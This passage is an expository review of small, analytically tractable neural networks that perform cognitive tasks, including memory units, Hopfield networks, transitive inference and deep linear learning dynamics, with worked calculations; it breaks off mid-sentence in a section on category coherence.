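# Small neural networks that perform cognitive tasks and can be analysed mathematically

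## What these models are and what makes a network tractable

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, so a network can perform a task well even though the people who trained it can't explain how. One response is to build small networks that still do a real task, such as holding a number in memory, weighing noisy evidence, inferring that A outranks C after learning that A outranks B and B outranks C, or picking up a rule from a few examples. Researchers also constrain the network's architecture, dynamics, size or inputs, for example by removing a nonlinearity or allowing only weights of a special form. The aim is a network that is tractable, meaning it can be analysed mathematically, and that still gets the answers right.

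These models perform cognitive tasks, whereas much other mathematics about the mind, such as an equation fitted to people's reaction times, describes data about a task. The network has to turn the task's inputs into correct responses, so anyone can check whether it succeeds.

Learning theorists build these networks to understand why training works. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can treat exactly and which gives them intuition about messier systems. Neuroscientists build the networks to find candidate mechanisms for brain circuits, but their hand-built models often miss the variety of activity in real neurons. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) gives this as one reason to train a network on the task instead, and adds that the trained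 network is only a starting point because researchers still have to analyse it.

Cognitive modellers look for one mechanism that explains several behaviours. For example, a brief look at a happy face makes the next neutral face seem happier, while a long look makes it seem slightly angry. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a single memory network that accounts for both effects. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain the inner workings of trained AI models, start with small networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released the tiny trained models in *AlgZoo*, argues that networks with a few hundred parameters probably have to be easy to understand before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.

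### Units, weights and training

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. Two activation functions appear throughout this literature. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) maps any total to a value between −1 and 1. A unit that returns its total unchanged is linear.

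Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the targets. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a linear unit with output y = wu has a weight w of 0.5, an input u of 2 and a target of 3. Its output is 1, so the loss ½(y − 3)² is 2 and the slope of the loss with respect to w is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight up to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 0.72. In a network with several layers, the backpropagation algorithm finds the slope for every weight by working backwards from the output.

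A recurrent neural network (RNN) adds memory. Its units feed back into one another, so their activity at one step depends on their activity at the step before:

x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + B u(t) + b)

y(t) = C x(t) + c

The hidden state x(t) is the list of unit activities at step t, and u(t) is the input. The matrix W holds the recurrent weights between units, B holds the input weights, and C holds the weights that produce the output y(t). The vectors b and c are biases, and f applies the activation function to each unit separately. The weights stay the same at every step. Neuroscientists often write the model in continuous time as τ dx/dt = −x + f(Wx + Bu + b), where the term −x makes activity decay at a speed set by τ unless the f term sustains it.

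### A memory with one unit

The smallest recurrent network that does anything useful has one linear unit, an input weight of 1 and no bias:

x(t+1) = w x(t) + u(t)

Suppose the task is to hold a number. The unit starts at zero, receives the number 5 once, and after that its input is zero. The state jumps to 5, and every later step multiplies it by w. If w is 1, the state stays at 5 indefinitely. If w is 0.9, the state after ten steps is 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.74, roughly 35 per cent of the original number. If w is 1.1, the state after ten steps has grown to nearly 13.

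A fixed point is a hidden state that stays unchanged while the input is constant. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives the fixed point x* = u/(1 − w) when w ≠ 1. With w = 0.9 and no input, the only fixed point is 0, and a constant input of 1 moves it to 10. A small displacement from the fixed point is multiplied by w at each step, so it dies away if |w| < 1 (a stable fixed point) and grows if |w| > 1 (an unstable one). At w = 1 with no input, every number is a fixed point, so the unit can store any value. But a displacement then neither grows nor shrinks, so the unit can't correct a stored value that noise has disturbed.

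Two units can do slightly better if, at each step, each keeps 0.6 of its own activity and receives 0.4 of the other's. From a starting state of (8, 2), the network moves to (5.6, 4.4), and after three steps it is at about (5.02, 4.98). The average of the two activities stays at 5, while the difference between them shrinks by a factor of five at every step. This is because W has an eigenvalue of 1 along the direction (1, 1) and an eigenvalue of 0.2 along (1, −1). The states with equal activities form a line of fixed points, and all other states converge to it.

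Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow; this one is a line attractor. They also point out that it requires finely tuned weights, because feedback has to cancel decay precisely. In continuous time, the activity of one linear unit with self-feedback w decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − w), so if τ is a tenth of a second, a ten-second memory requires w to be within one per cent of 1.

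The brain may contain such a circuit for holding the eyes still after each eye movement, even in the dark. *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) reinterpreted existing data on the responsible brainstem and cerebellar network as evidence for an attractive line of fixed points. *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator* (Okamura, Baker and Hirata, 2011) describes the circuit as perfect, leaky or unstable, which matches w equal to, below or above 1. The one-unit version has also served as a scientific model. *The autapse* describes it as a single neuron with a synapse onto itself, which stores a graded value when its parameters are right. Because it has only one unit, it can't reproduce the way a brain spreads persistent activity over many cells.

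The same equation also describes how a network can accumulate evidence. In a standard laboratory task, an animal watches moving dots and reports their overall direction. Yang and Wang reduce this to a stream of noisy numbers, positive for choice A and negative for choice B, with the sign of their average as the correct response. A unit with w = 1 adds up the stream, so the sign of its state is always correct. A leaky unit gives early evidence less weight and can be wrong. If the inputs are 2, then nine zeros, then −1, the total is +1 and the correct answer is A. But with w = 0.9 the unit's state ends at 0.70 − 1, or about −0.30, so its answer is B.

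### What "tractable" can mean

Researchers use different criteria for calling a network tractable. The one-unit memory meets all of them, so it is a good example for showing how they differ.

They may have a formula for what the trained network computes. For the one-unit memory it is

x(t) = wᵗ x(0) + wᵗ⁻¹ u(0) + … + w u(t−2) + u(t−1)

This covers every possible input at once, and it exhibits the forgetting directly: evidence that is k steps older counts wᵏ times as much.

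Finding a formula for how the network learns is a separate problem from finding one for what it computes. If a modeller trains the unit to hold the number 1 for a single time step, with the loss ½(w − 1)² and very small gradient descent steps, the weight follows w(s) = 1 − (1 − w₀)e⁻ˢ, where s is training time and w₀ is the starting weight. If the unit must hold the number for ten time steps, the loss becomes ½(w¹⁰ − 1)² and learning becomes difficult, although the trained unit would compute exactly the same thing. From a starting weight of 0.5, the slope of the loss is about −0.02 and the weight hardly moves. From 1.5, the slope is about 21,800 and any ordinary learning rate moves the weight far past its target. Yang and Wang describe the general case, in which the slope involves a product of many copies of the recurrent matrix and so tends to vanish or explode as the number of time steps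 grows.

A complete list of fixed points gives every state where the network can come to rest. The list needs to be complete because an omitted fixed point could be one of the network's memories. Passing the unit's feedback through tanh, with w = 2 and no input, gives the fixed-point equation x = tanh(2x), which has three solutions, 0 and roughly ±0.96. Zero is unstable and the other two are stable. The unit can therefore store one bit (positive or negative) and recover from small disturbances, but it can no longer store a graded value.

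It also matters whether a person can see the network's whole state in a plot. A state of one number can be plotted on a line and a state of two numbers on a plane, where arrows from each state to the next show all the behaviour for a given input. Such a plot often suggests the mechanism, but it does not prove anything or give a formula. For a network of a thousand units, a plot can only show a projection of the state.

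The last meaning is that we can deduce a network's accuracy from its weights and structure, without averaging over sampled inputs. The resulting figure is called a mechanistic estimate. In the dots example, let the correct answer now be the dots' true direction, which noise can hide. Each of 100 inputs is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The final state is then Gaussian too, so its mean and standard deviation determine how often its sign is right. With w = 1, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 10, which gives an accuracy of 84 per cent. With w = 0.9, the mean is about 1.0 and the standard deviation about 2.3, and accuracy drops to 67 per cent.

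Having few parameters guarantees none of these, because whether a network can be analysed mathematically depends on its structure. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding them. Larger networks can even be easier to analyse. Simon and colleagues explain that in one version of the limit of infinitely many units per layer, the weights barely change during training and the trained network reduces to a known form of regression.

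### From designed memories to trained networks

The early models were tractable because their makers specified the weights directly. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, studied how N units, each either on (1) or off (0), could store several patterns and recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy. For each stored pattern, his rule adds 1 to the weight between two units if the pattern puts them in the same state and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. Each unit updates at random moments, switching on if its total weighted input is positive and off if it is negative.

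The weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. This symmetry makes the analysis possible because it allowed Hopfield to define an energy, minus one half of the sum of Tᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ over all pairs i and j, where Tᵢⱼ is the weight between two units and Vᵢ and Vⱼ are their states. When a unit changes state, the energy changes by minus the product of the unit's change in state and its input. A unit switches on only when its input is positive and off only when it is negative, so the energy can't rise. The activity therefore moves to lower energy until it reaches a fixed point.

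Hopfield also estimated accuracy from the storage rule alone. With 10 patterns in 100 units, he calculated a 0.91 per cent chance of error per unit and hence about a 40 per cent chance of recalling a pattern perfectly. His simulation gave 60 per cent, so the estimate was only roughly right. Recall failed badly once the number of patterns passed about 0.15 times the number of units. We also can't list the fixed points from the energy argument. With 5 patterns in 30 units, about a tenth of random starts ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

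Connectionism, a movement of the 1980s, modelled thinking with networks of simple units whose weights were set by training. David Rumelhart and colleagues published a standard account of backpropagation in 1986. Yang and Wang trace the use of trained networks to work by Zipser and Andersen in 1988 for neuroscience and by Cohen and colleagues in 1990 for cognitive science. Jeffrey Elman named the simple recurrent network, whose update equation appears above, in a 1990 paper. Training made harder tasks possible, but modellers no longer had an explanation of how the network performed them, because they had specified only what it should output.

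Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, went after the explanation once training was over. They wrote the network as dx/dt = F(x), so that F(x) is the velocity of the hidden state, and defined

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

This quantity is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. A computer can start from many states that the network visits during its task and follow q downhill from each one until it stops decreasing. This method can also find saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Running the network forwards finds only stable fixed points, and running it backwards finds only those that are unstable in every direction. Close to any fixed point the network behaves almost linearly, so the eigenvalue analysis from the two-unit example applies.

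Their main example was a network of 1,000 units that remembers three bits. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrive on three input lines, and each of three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own line. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen are saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two have four unstable directions and no obvious function. To test whether the saddles are involved in switching between memories, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased one pulse from zero to full strength. The state passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the other memory. This is decent evidence that they are involved, because it comes from intervening on the network and not just from plotting its dynamics. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, a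 redundancy that a designer would have had no reason to include and that Hopfield-type memories do not show.

Fixed points alone do not always explain how a network remembers. A 100-unit network that had to output the average of the last two pulses must remember two graded values, and a designer would give it a plane of fixed points. Training produced only two true fixed points and a sheet of slow points, where the state drifts too slowly to matter much during a trial of about 30 seconds. The one-unit memory also relies on slow drift when w = 0.999. Its only fixed point is zero, yet it keeps 99 per cent of a number over ten steps, so even a complete list of its fixed points would not reveal the memory.

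Sussillo and Barak deliberately kept their tasks simple and left open whether the method would work on harder ones. It also analyses only one trained network at a time, and a search from 600 starting points isn't guaranteed to find everything. Getting a list that is guaranteed to be complete, or a formula that holds for a whole family of networks, requires constraining the network itself.

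## Choosing the question, the task and the constraint

The right constraint depends on what the modeller wants to find out, so the work starts with a question that studying a small network could answer. "How does the brain reason about relations?" is too broad, because nobody could say which result would settle it. Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) started from roughly that question in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* and narrowed it. Researchers often study relational reasoning through navigation or language, where testable hypotheses about neural activity are hard to derive, so Kay and colleagues chose a task with one relation. In transitive inference, a subject learns the neighbouring pairs of a hidden order (A beats B, B beats C) and must then pick the higher item in new pairs. They could then ask whether a network trained only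 on neighbouring pairs gets the other pairs right, and what inside it produces the answers.

The reduced task has to keep the feature the question is about. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) uses transitive inference as a stand-in for the search for logical proofs, because longer problems in both require combining more intermediate relations. Transitive inference would be a poor stand-in for studying how a prover picks useful axioms.

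A clear question also narrows the choice of constraint. The table covers four common constraints. The last row is about transformers, the networks behind large language models, which use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in a text.

| Question | Constraint | What a modeller can then derive |
|---|---|---|
| How does learning unfold? | A deep linear network (several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them), sometimes with gates that switch units or pathways on and off | The course of learning |
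| How does a circuit hold and select information? | A low-rank RNN, whose recurrent weight matrix is a sum of a few outer products (a column of numbers times a row) | Equations for the few variables that describe its recurrent activity |
| What strategy does an individual use? | An RNN with only a few units, or with units whose response consists of straight segments | A plot of the whole hidden state, or a list of fixed points |
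| How does a transformer use its context? | Linear attention (attention without its softmax function) or very few layers | A formula or a circuit for how examples in the prompt affect the output |

If several constraints would each make the question answerable, the weakest is the best choice, because every extra restriction is another possible reason for the result. Kay and colleagues argued for restricting the architecture as little as possible. Primates, birds, rodents and insects all perform transitive inference, so it probably doesn't depend on highly specialised wiring.

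### Reducing the task to inputs and targets

A network's version of a laboratory task replaces the instructions, screen and reward with a list of inputs, a rule for how often each occurs, and a target for each. *PsychRNN* (Ehrlich, Stone and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python package for defining tasks explicitly in this way for recurrent networks. The user writes one function that picks the details of each trial, such as the direction and strength of moving dots, and another that returns the input, target output and mask for every time step. The mask determines which time steps count towards the loss. In the package's dots task, the mask is zero while the stimulus is on, so the loss penalises errors in the final choice but does not directly constrain the output while evidence is arriving.

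Users can also forbid particular connections, freeze others at fixed values, or make each unit either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. A curriculum option moves the network to a harder version of the task once its accuracy passes a threshold. Stimulus and delay lengths are parameters, so users can easily check whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice of delay. The package trains the networks, but users have to analyse them separately.

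Mathematical analysis needs inputs whose statistics the modeller can write down. Take one linear unit with output wx and target t. Its average loss is

½E[(t − wx)²] = ½(E[t²] − 2wE[tx] + w²E[x²])

where E means the average over trials. The best weight is therefore E[tx]/E[x²], and nothing else about the inputs matters. If E[tx] is 2 and E[x²] is 4, the best weight is 0.5. Nobody can write down such averages for everything an animal might see, so modellers simplify the inputs, usually in one of four ways.

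The most drastic option is a one-hot code, which gives each item its own input unit, set to 1 when the item is present and 0 otherwise. All items are then equally different from one another, so a crow is as different from a raven as it is from a teapot. The code also removes everything else a learner might already know about the items. Kay and colleagues used a slightly looser code, in which each item is a random list of 100 numbers and the correlation between two items is typically only about 0.1.

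Modellers who keep several features per item often make those features uncorrelated so that they can solve for each weight separately. This can remove errors that would otherwise occur partway through learning. Suppose the target equals feature 1, feature 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with feature 1, and both have a variance of 1. The best weights are 1 and 0, but gradient descent from zero at first raises the second weight 0.8 times as fast as the first, and later brings it back down. If the features are uncorrelated, the second weight stays at zero throughout learning.

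With Gaussian inputs, the modeller can calculate accuracy from a mean and a variance, as in the earlier dots example. However, Gaussian inputs exclude streams in which most moments are uninformative and one is decisive. A Gaussian stream can have the same mean and variance as such a stream without containing a decisive moment.

When the stimulus is constant apart from added noise, as in the dots task, the modeller can look for the network's fixed points for that stimulus. But every moment is then equally informative, and the underlying evidence never changes direction during training. The network's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether it could detect such a change.

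### The smallest-weight solution to transitive inference

Transitive inference with one-hot items is simple enough to solve by hand. The network sees two items in order and has one weight for each item in each position, so its output is

f(first, second) = u(first) + v(second)

A positive output means that the first item wins. Training uses A with B and B with C, in both orders, with targets of 1 and −1:

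u(A) + v(B) = 1

u(B) + v(A) = −1

u(B) + v(C) = 1

u(C) + v(B) = −1

There are six weights and only four equations, so many solutions fit. The output for the untrained pair A and C is u(A) + v(C), and adding the two equations whose targets are 1 gives

u(A) + v(C) = 2 − [u(B) + v(B)]

The training pairs therefore do not determine the answer for A and C. That answer depends on u(B) + v(B), the output for B against itself, which never occurs in training. For example, if u(B) = v(B) = 1.5, the training pairs require u(A) = v(C) = −0.5 and u(C) = v(A) = −2.5. This network gets all four training pairs exactly right, but its output for A and C is −1, so it picks C.

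The wrong solution needs large weights, whose squares sum to 17.5. The smallest possible sum is 4. Two of the equations contain only u(A), u(C) and v(B), which appear in no other equation. The squares of these three weights sum to (1 − v(B))² + (1 + v(B))² + v(B)², or 2 + 3v(B)², which is smallest when v(B) is zero. The same reasoning makes u(B) zero. The weights for A, B and C are then 1, 0 and −1 in the first position and −1, 0 and 1 in the second, and the output for A and C is 2. Gradient descent finds this solution if the weights start at zero, even without an explicit penalty on large weights.

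So the network generalises, and its output is twice as large for the untrained pair as for the trained ones. With five items, the first-position weights are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the output equals the number of places between the items. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the output, the network is right 84 per cent of the time for neighbours and 98 per cent for items two places apart. People and animals also tend to be more accurate for items further apart, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect.

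In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) obtained generalisation and the distance effect from ordinary least squares, without assuming order or transitivity. The fitted classifier also produces a ranking when items are presented singly. In the three-item example, A, B and C alone in the first position give 1, 0 and −1, and choosing between two items amounts to subtracting one rank from the other. Transitive choices alone are therefore poor evidence of logical deduction.

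Training on each pair in both orders matters because, if the higher item always came first, every target would be 1 and a network could fit the data by always picking the first item. The smallest-weight solution would set u(A), v(B), u(B) and v(C) to 0.5 and leave the other weights at zero. Its output for C followed by B would be 0.5, which is wrong.

### Checking that the constrained network can do the task

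A constraint can make a task impossible, and sometimes a short proof shows this before any training. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The outputs for A–B, B–C and C–A together use each of the six weights once, and so do the outputs for B–A, C–B and A–C. The two sets of outputs must therefore have the same sum, but their targets sum to 3 and −3. No additive network can learn the task, and least squares makes every output zero.

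Cheng and Lippl (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions*, encountered this limit because they were studying how a learner can follow a rule and still memorise an exception to it. They increased the network's complexity "by one step", using a hidden layer with fixed random weights and a nonlinearity. Training changes only the output weights.

This is a good example of choosing the weakest constraint, because the model can still be analysed mathematically. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) showed in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* that a single number, the conjunctivity factor α, determines how such models behave on transitive inference. It measures how much the hidden layer represents a pair as a unit rather than as two separate items. At α = 0 the model is the additive network, and at α = 1 it is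 a lookup table, because every pair is unrelated to every other.

The three-item case shows how α works. The output for any pair is a sum over the trained pairs, each of which contributes a coefficient times its similarity to the pair being tested. If the random layer is very wide, then after rescaling the similarity is 1 for identical pairs, s for pairs that share one item in the same position, and 0 otherwise, with α = 1 − 2s. By symmetry, A–B and B–C have a coefficient of a, and the reversed pairs have −a. A–B shares its second item with C–B, so its output is a − sa. Setting that to 1 gives a = 1/(1 − s). The untrained pair A–C shares its first item with A–B and its second with B–C, so

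f(A, C) = 2s/(1 − s) = 2(1 − α)/(1 + α)

This is 2 at α = 0, as before, and 0 at α = 1, where the model has no basis for an answer. A typical network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has an α of about 0.15, which gives a value of 1.48. In rock-paper-scissors, each trained pair overlaps with two pairs that have the opposite target. The condition therefore becomes a(1 − 2s) = 1, or a = 1/α, so the task is learnable for any α above zero.

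*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) gives a formula for the ranks in lists of any length. With seven items and α = 0.15, the formula gives outputs of 0.53 for C–E, 0.62 for B–D and 1.24 for B–F, while every trained pair has an output of 1. The distance effect remains among the untrained pairs, but the closest of them now have smaller outputs than the memorised pairs.

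Exceptions make generalisation more fragile. For a seven-item list in which E beats C, the 2025 analysis found that α has to be below 0.3 for the model to generalise correctly. According to the later paper, errors arise because the ranks tend to run backwards inside the loop that the exception creates, which lowers the ranks of items before the loop and raises those of items after it. If this goes far enough, the last item before the loop loses to the first item after it. A stronger penalty on large weights makes this worse, although small weights were what made the three-item network generalise.

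### Networks that learn the pairs but not the order

The calculation for A and C relied on features that stay fixed during training. Lippl and colleagues also analysed networks in the "rich regime", where the hidden layer learns its own features. Such learning improves generalisation on many tasks, but here the networks generalised poorly. They also minimised the size of their weights, but this included the hidden weights, which produced a local code for the training pairs that lacks transitivity. Whether small weights produce transitivity therefore depends on which weights can change.

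Kay and colleagues departed from the simple model in a different way, by separating the two items with a delay, so the network had to remember the first until the second arrived. Their RNNs had 100 tanh units and learned the six neighbouring pairs of a seven-item list. They trained all the weights in some networks and only the recurrent weights in others. They also varied the size of the starting weights and the penalties on large weights and high activity. They trained 200 networks for each of ten combinations of these settings.

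All 2,000 networks answered every training pair correctly, but 327 failed on at least some of the untrained pairs. All 400 networks with strong penalties and small starting weights generalised fully. With no penalties and large starting weights, 162 of 200 generalised fully when training changed all the weights, and 65 of 200 when it changed just the recurrent weights.

In the networks with only recurrent learning, weakening the penalties alone cut the number that generalised from 200 to 181, and then doubling the starting strength of the recurrent weights cut it to 165. This agrees with the hand calculation, in which the training pairs did not determine the answer and large weights could make it wrong. By contrast, all 200 feedforward models that Kay and colleagues trained without a delay generalised. A modeller who had used only the version without a delay could have concluded that learning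 the pairs is enough to produce transitive inference.

### Shortcuts and how to catch them

Even correct answers to untrained pairs may not be evidence of inference. In the three-item task, A always wins and C always loses, so a learner can choose A over C without using B. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes how Bryant and Trabasso avoided this problem in experiments with children by using five rods of different lengths and testing B against D. B and D each win one training comparison and lose another, so a learner can't choose between them by counting wins.

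A seven-item list has 15 untrained pairs, and nine of them include A or G. A network that had learned only that A wins and G loses, and guessed on the other pairs, would average 80 per cent across all 15. Accuracy on the six interior pairs is more informative, so Cheng and Lippl reported end pairs and interior pairs separately when they fine-tuned language models on ordered lists.

Another possible shortcut is to choose whatever has won most often. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues tested this in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (2017) by showing only the pair F–G before teaching a seven-item list. F was therefore rewarded heavily despite ranking second from last. This early training did not disrupt learning of the list. Humans were briefly biased towards F but quickly lost the bias, while monkeys, who completed many sessions, learned to expect new items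 to beat F.

The additive network can account for only part of this. Training on F–G alone gives F a first-position weight of 0.5, so the network at first chooses F over any new item, and training on the whole list then removes this bias. But the network can't learn the monkeys' expectation, because the one-hot code gives each new item its own input unit with a weight of zero, so nothing learned on one list carries over to the next.

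*Reward associations do not explain transitive inference* used a stricter control, in which the amount of reward attached to each item conflicted with its place in the list. Reinforcement learning algorithms that rely only on reward associations could not reach high accuracy even after extensive training, but monkeys learned to choose by order.

Simpler tasks need the same care. In the dots example, a network that used only the last of the 100 inputs would be right 54 per cent of the time. If a modeller made the task easier by raising the mean input from 0.1 to 2, that network would be right 98 per cent of the time, so high accuracy would no longer show that a network accumulates evidence. The modeller could test for accumulation with trials in which strong early evidence favours one answer and a weak final input favours the other.

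### Tasks that allow several mechanisms

Ruling out shortcuts can still leave more than one genuine solution. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes networks trained to learn new orderings within 30 trials. Different training runs produced two strategies that performed only slightly differently. They were much easier to tell apart on a list-linking test, in which the learner acquires two lists, sees one pair that connects them, and must then compare items across the lists. Only the networks with the better strategy could do this.

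The additive network shows why the test is hard. Suppose it has learned A–B–C and D–E–F separately, so each list has ranks of 1, 0 and −1. It then learns that C beats D, without seeing the old pairs again. Gradient descent changes only the weights for C and D, whose ranks move to 0.5 and −0.5. B and E remain tied at 0, and C now wrongly beats B. To solve the problem, a learner must also change the ranks of items that are not being shown.

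Behaviour on an existing task can sometimes distinguish between mechanisms. Among the RNNs of Kay and colleagues, the fully trainable ones with the strongest constraints typically subtracted one item's value from the other's, which is an intuitive solution. These RNNs also differed from the other main variants in how their response times depended on whether an end item came first or second. Human participants in a large experiment did not match that pattern. People doing the task with a delay therefore seem not to use subtraction, though a theorist would probably have proposed it first.

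### Simplifications that delete the phenomenon

The additive network can only learn an order gradually and store it in its weights. People can also reason from premises they have just read. If Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, most people can work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, argue that this is a different strategy with the opposite distance effect. Comparing stored ranks gets easier as items get further apart, while reasoning through the premises gets harder because it takes more steps, and each step can fail. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and any failure makes the answer wrong, accuracy is 90 per cent over two steps and 74 per cent over six.

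Two held-out tests separated the strategies. After training on one seven-item order, 40 people compared familiar items with no useful premises shown, and new items with the premises shown. As the distance between two items in the order grew, people became more accurate on familiar items and less accurate on new ones. Small transformers showed the same reversal, although their initial training had taught them to reason through premises step by step. Russin and colleagues also found it in 15 of 18 large language models, which had no such special training. They tested these models on facts such as countries' populations and on made-up relations between people.

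A model with one fixed order and no premises in its input could never show this reversal, however well it fitted the standard distance effect. The remedy is to add what the task left out. Russin and colleagues did this for prior knowledge as well. They trained transformers on data in which one order was very common, then supplied premises that reversed it. When the networks answered immediately, they mostly followed the familiar order and contradicted the premises. When they could generate intermediate steps, their answers shifted towards the premises, and pairs further apart needed more steps.

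## Linear and gated networks, whose learning can be solved

Transitive inference was simple enough to solve by hand because the additive network had only one layer of weights. A second layer lets a network form its own internal features, but it usually makes the course of training impossible to calculate. Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between their layers, are an exception. With two layers, the output is

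y = W₂W₁x

The product of two matrices is another matrix, so a one-layer network with the weights W₂W₁ would compute the same function. But the extra layer changes how the network learns.

### The learning curve of a single mode

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so y = w₂w₁x. Suppose the input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let s be the average of the target times the input. The best value for the product w₂w₁ is then s. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

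τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₂w₁)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₂w₁)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each equation contains the other weight as a factor. Two small weights therefore both change slowly, and as one grows the other speeds up. This makes learning nonlinear even though the output is a linear function of the input.

If we multiply the first equation by w₁ and the second by w₂, their right-hand sides become equal, so w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training. Weights that start out equal ("balanced") therefore stay equal. Let a be the product w₂w₁. The product rule then gives

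τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that larger networks can follow the same equation once we split the task into modes. They began with a matrix Σ that holds the average of every target times every input. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode. It links a pattern v across the inputs to a pattern u across the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, gradient descent follows

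τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Now suppose each mode starts with its own direction r in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others, and with equal weights on either side:

W₁ = √a₁ r₁v₁ᵀ + √a₂ r₂v₂ᵀ + …

W₂ = √a₁ u₁r₁ᵀ + √a₂ u₂r₂ᵀ + …

When we substitute these into the two learning equations, all the products between different modes vanish. Each mode then follows τ da/dt = 2a(s − a) on its own, and a problem with thousands of interacting weights becomes one short equation per mode. The time a mode takes to grow from a₀ to a is

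t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

Starting from 0.001, a mode with s = 4 reaches half strength after (τ/8) ln 3999, or about 1.04τ. A mode with s = 1 takes (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. At time 2τ, the strong mode is more than 99.9 per cent complete and the weak one is about 5 per cent complete. In a one-layer network, where τ da/dt = s − a, both modes reach half strength at 0.69τ when they start from zero, so the order of learning comes from the extra layer.

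The extra layer also produces plateaus. The weaker mode takes about 2.2τ to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength, almost regardless of its starting value. But cutting that value from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the time the mode takes to reach half strength. Small starting weights thus lead to a long plateau and then a fairly abrupt improvement, with no change in the data or the learning rate.

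Random starting weights don't have the special form that the derivation assumes, so Saxe and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. Their task had 32 items with 1,000 features each. Networks with small random weights stayed close to the predicted curves, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A network with tanh hidden units also followed the curves reasonably well, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem.

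*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* applies the same equation to successive generations of networks, where the strengths that one generation reaches become the targets for the next. If each generation trains for 2τ, the first network in the example above learns the two modes to strengths of about 4 and 0.05. The second network learns the strong mode again but not the weak one, which ends at about 0.001, almost exactly where it started.

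### Broad categories before fine ones

Children tend to distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish kinds of animal. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used the mode equation to explain why. Their network receives an item as input and learns to output its properties.

A version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The items are one-hot inputs, which satisfy the equation's conditions if we sum over the items instead of averaging. The task then has four modes, which we can find by hand. The times are for a starting strength of 0.001.

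| What the mode captures | Singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7, or 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals against plants | √3, or 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

The broad distinction has a larger singular value because more items and properties vary together along it. Saxe and colleagues derived the same ordering for a class of data in which properties pass down the branches of a family tree and occasionally change on the way. Earlier simulations of nonlinear networks had shown broad distinctions emerging first, but it was hard to tell which aspect of the training data was responsible.

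The model also makes mistakes that its training data never contained. Its estimate of whether a salmon can fly is a sum over modes. Once fully learned, the shared mode contributes 0.25, the animal mode adds 0.25 because one of the two animals flies, and the canary–salmon mode subtracts 0.5. The network learns the first two modes earlier, so the estimate rises to about 0.38 at 2.6τ and then returns to zero. Children also hold false beliefs they could not have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones. In a one-layer network that starts from zero, all the modes grow in proportion to one another, so the estimate stays at zero.

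Saxe and colleagues also asked when a network can find a category at all. Suppose a category consists of K₁ items that tend to share K₂ features, hidden among N₁ items and N₂ features. Members have each of these features with probability p, and the background rate is q. The network's success depends only on the category's coherence:

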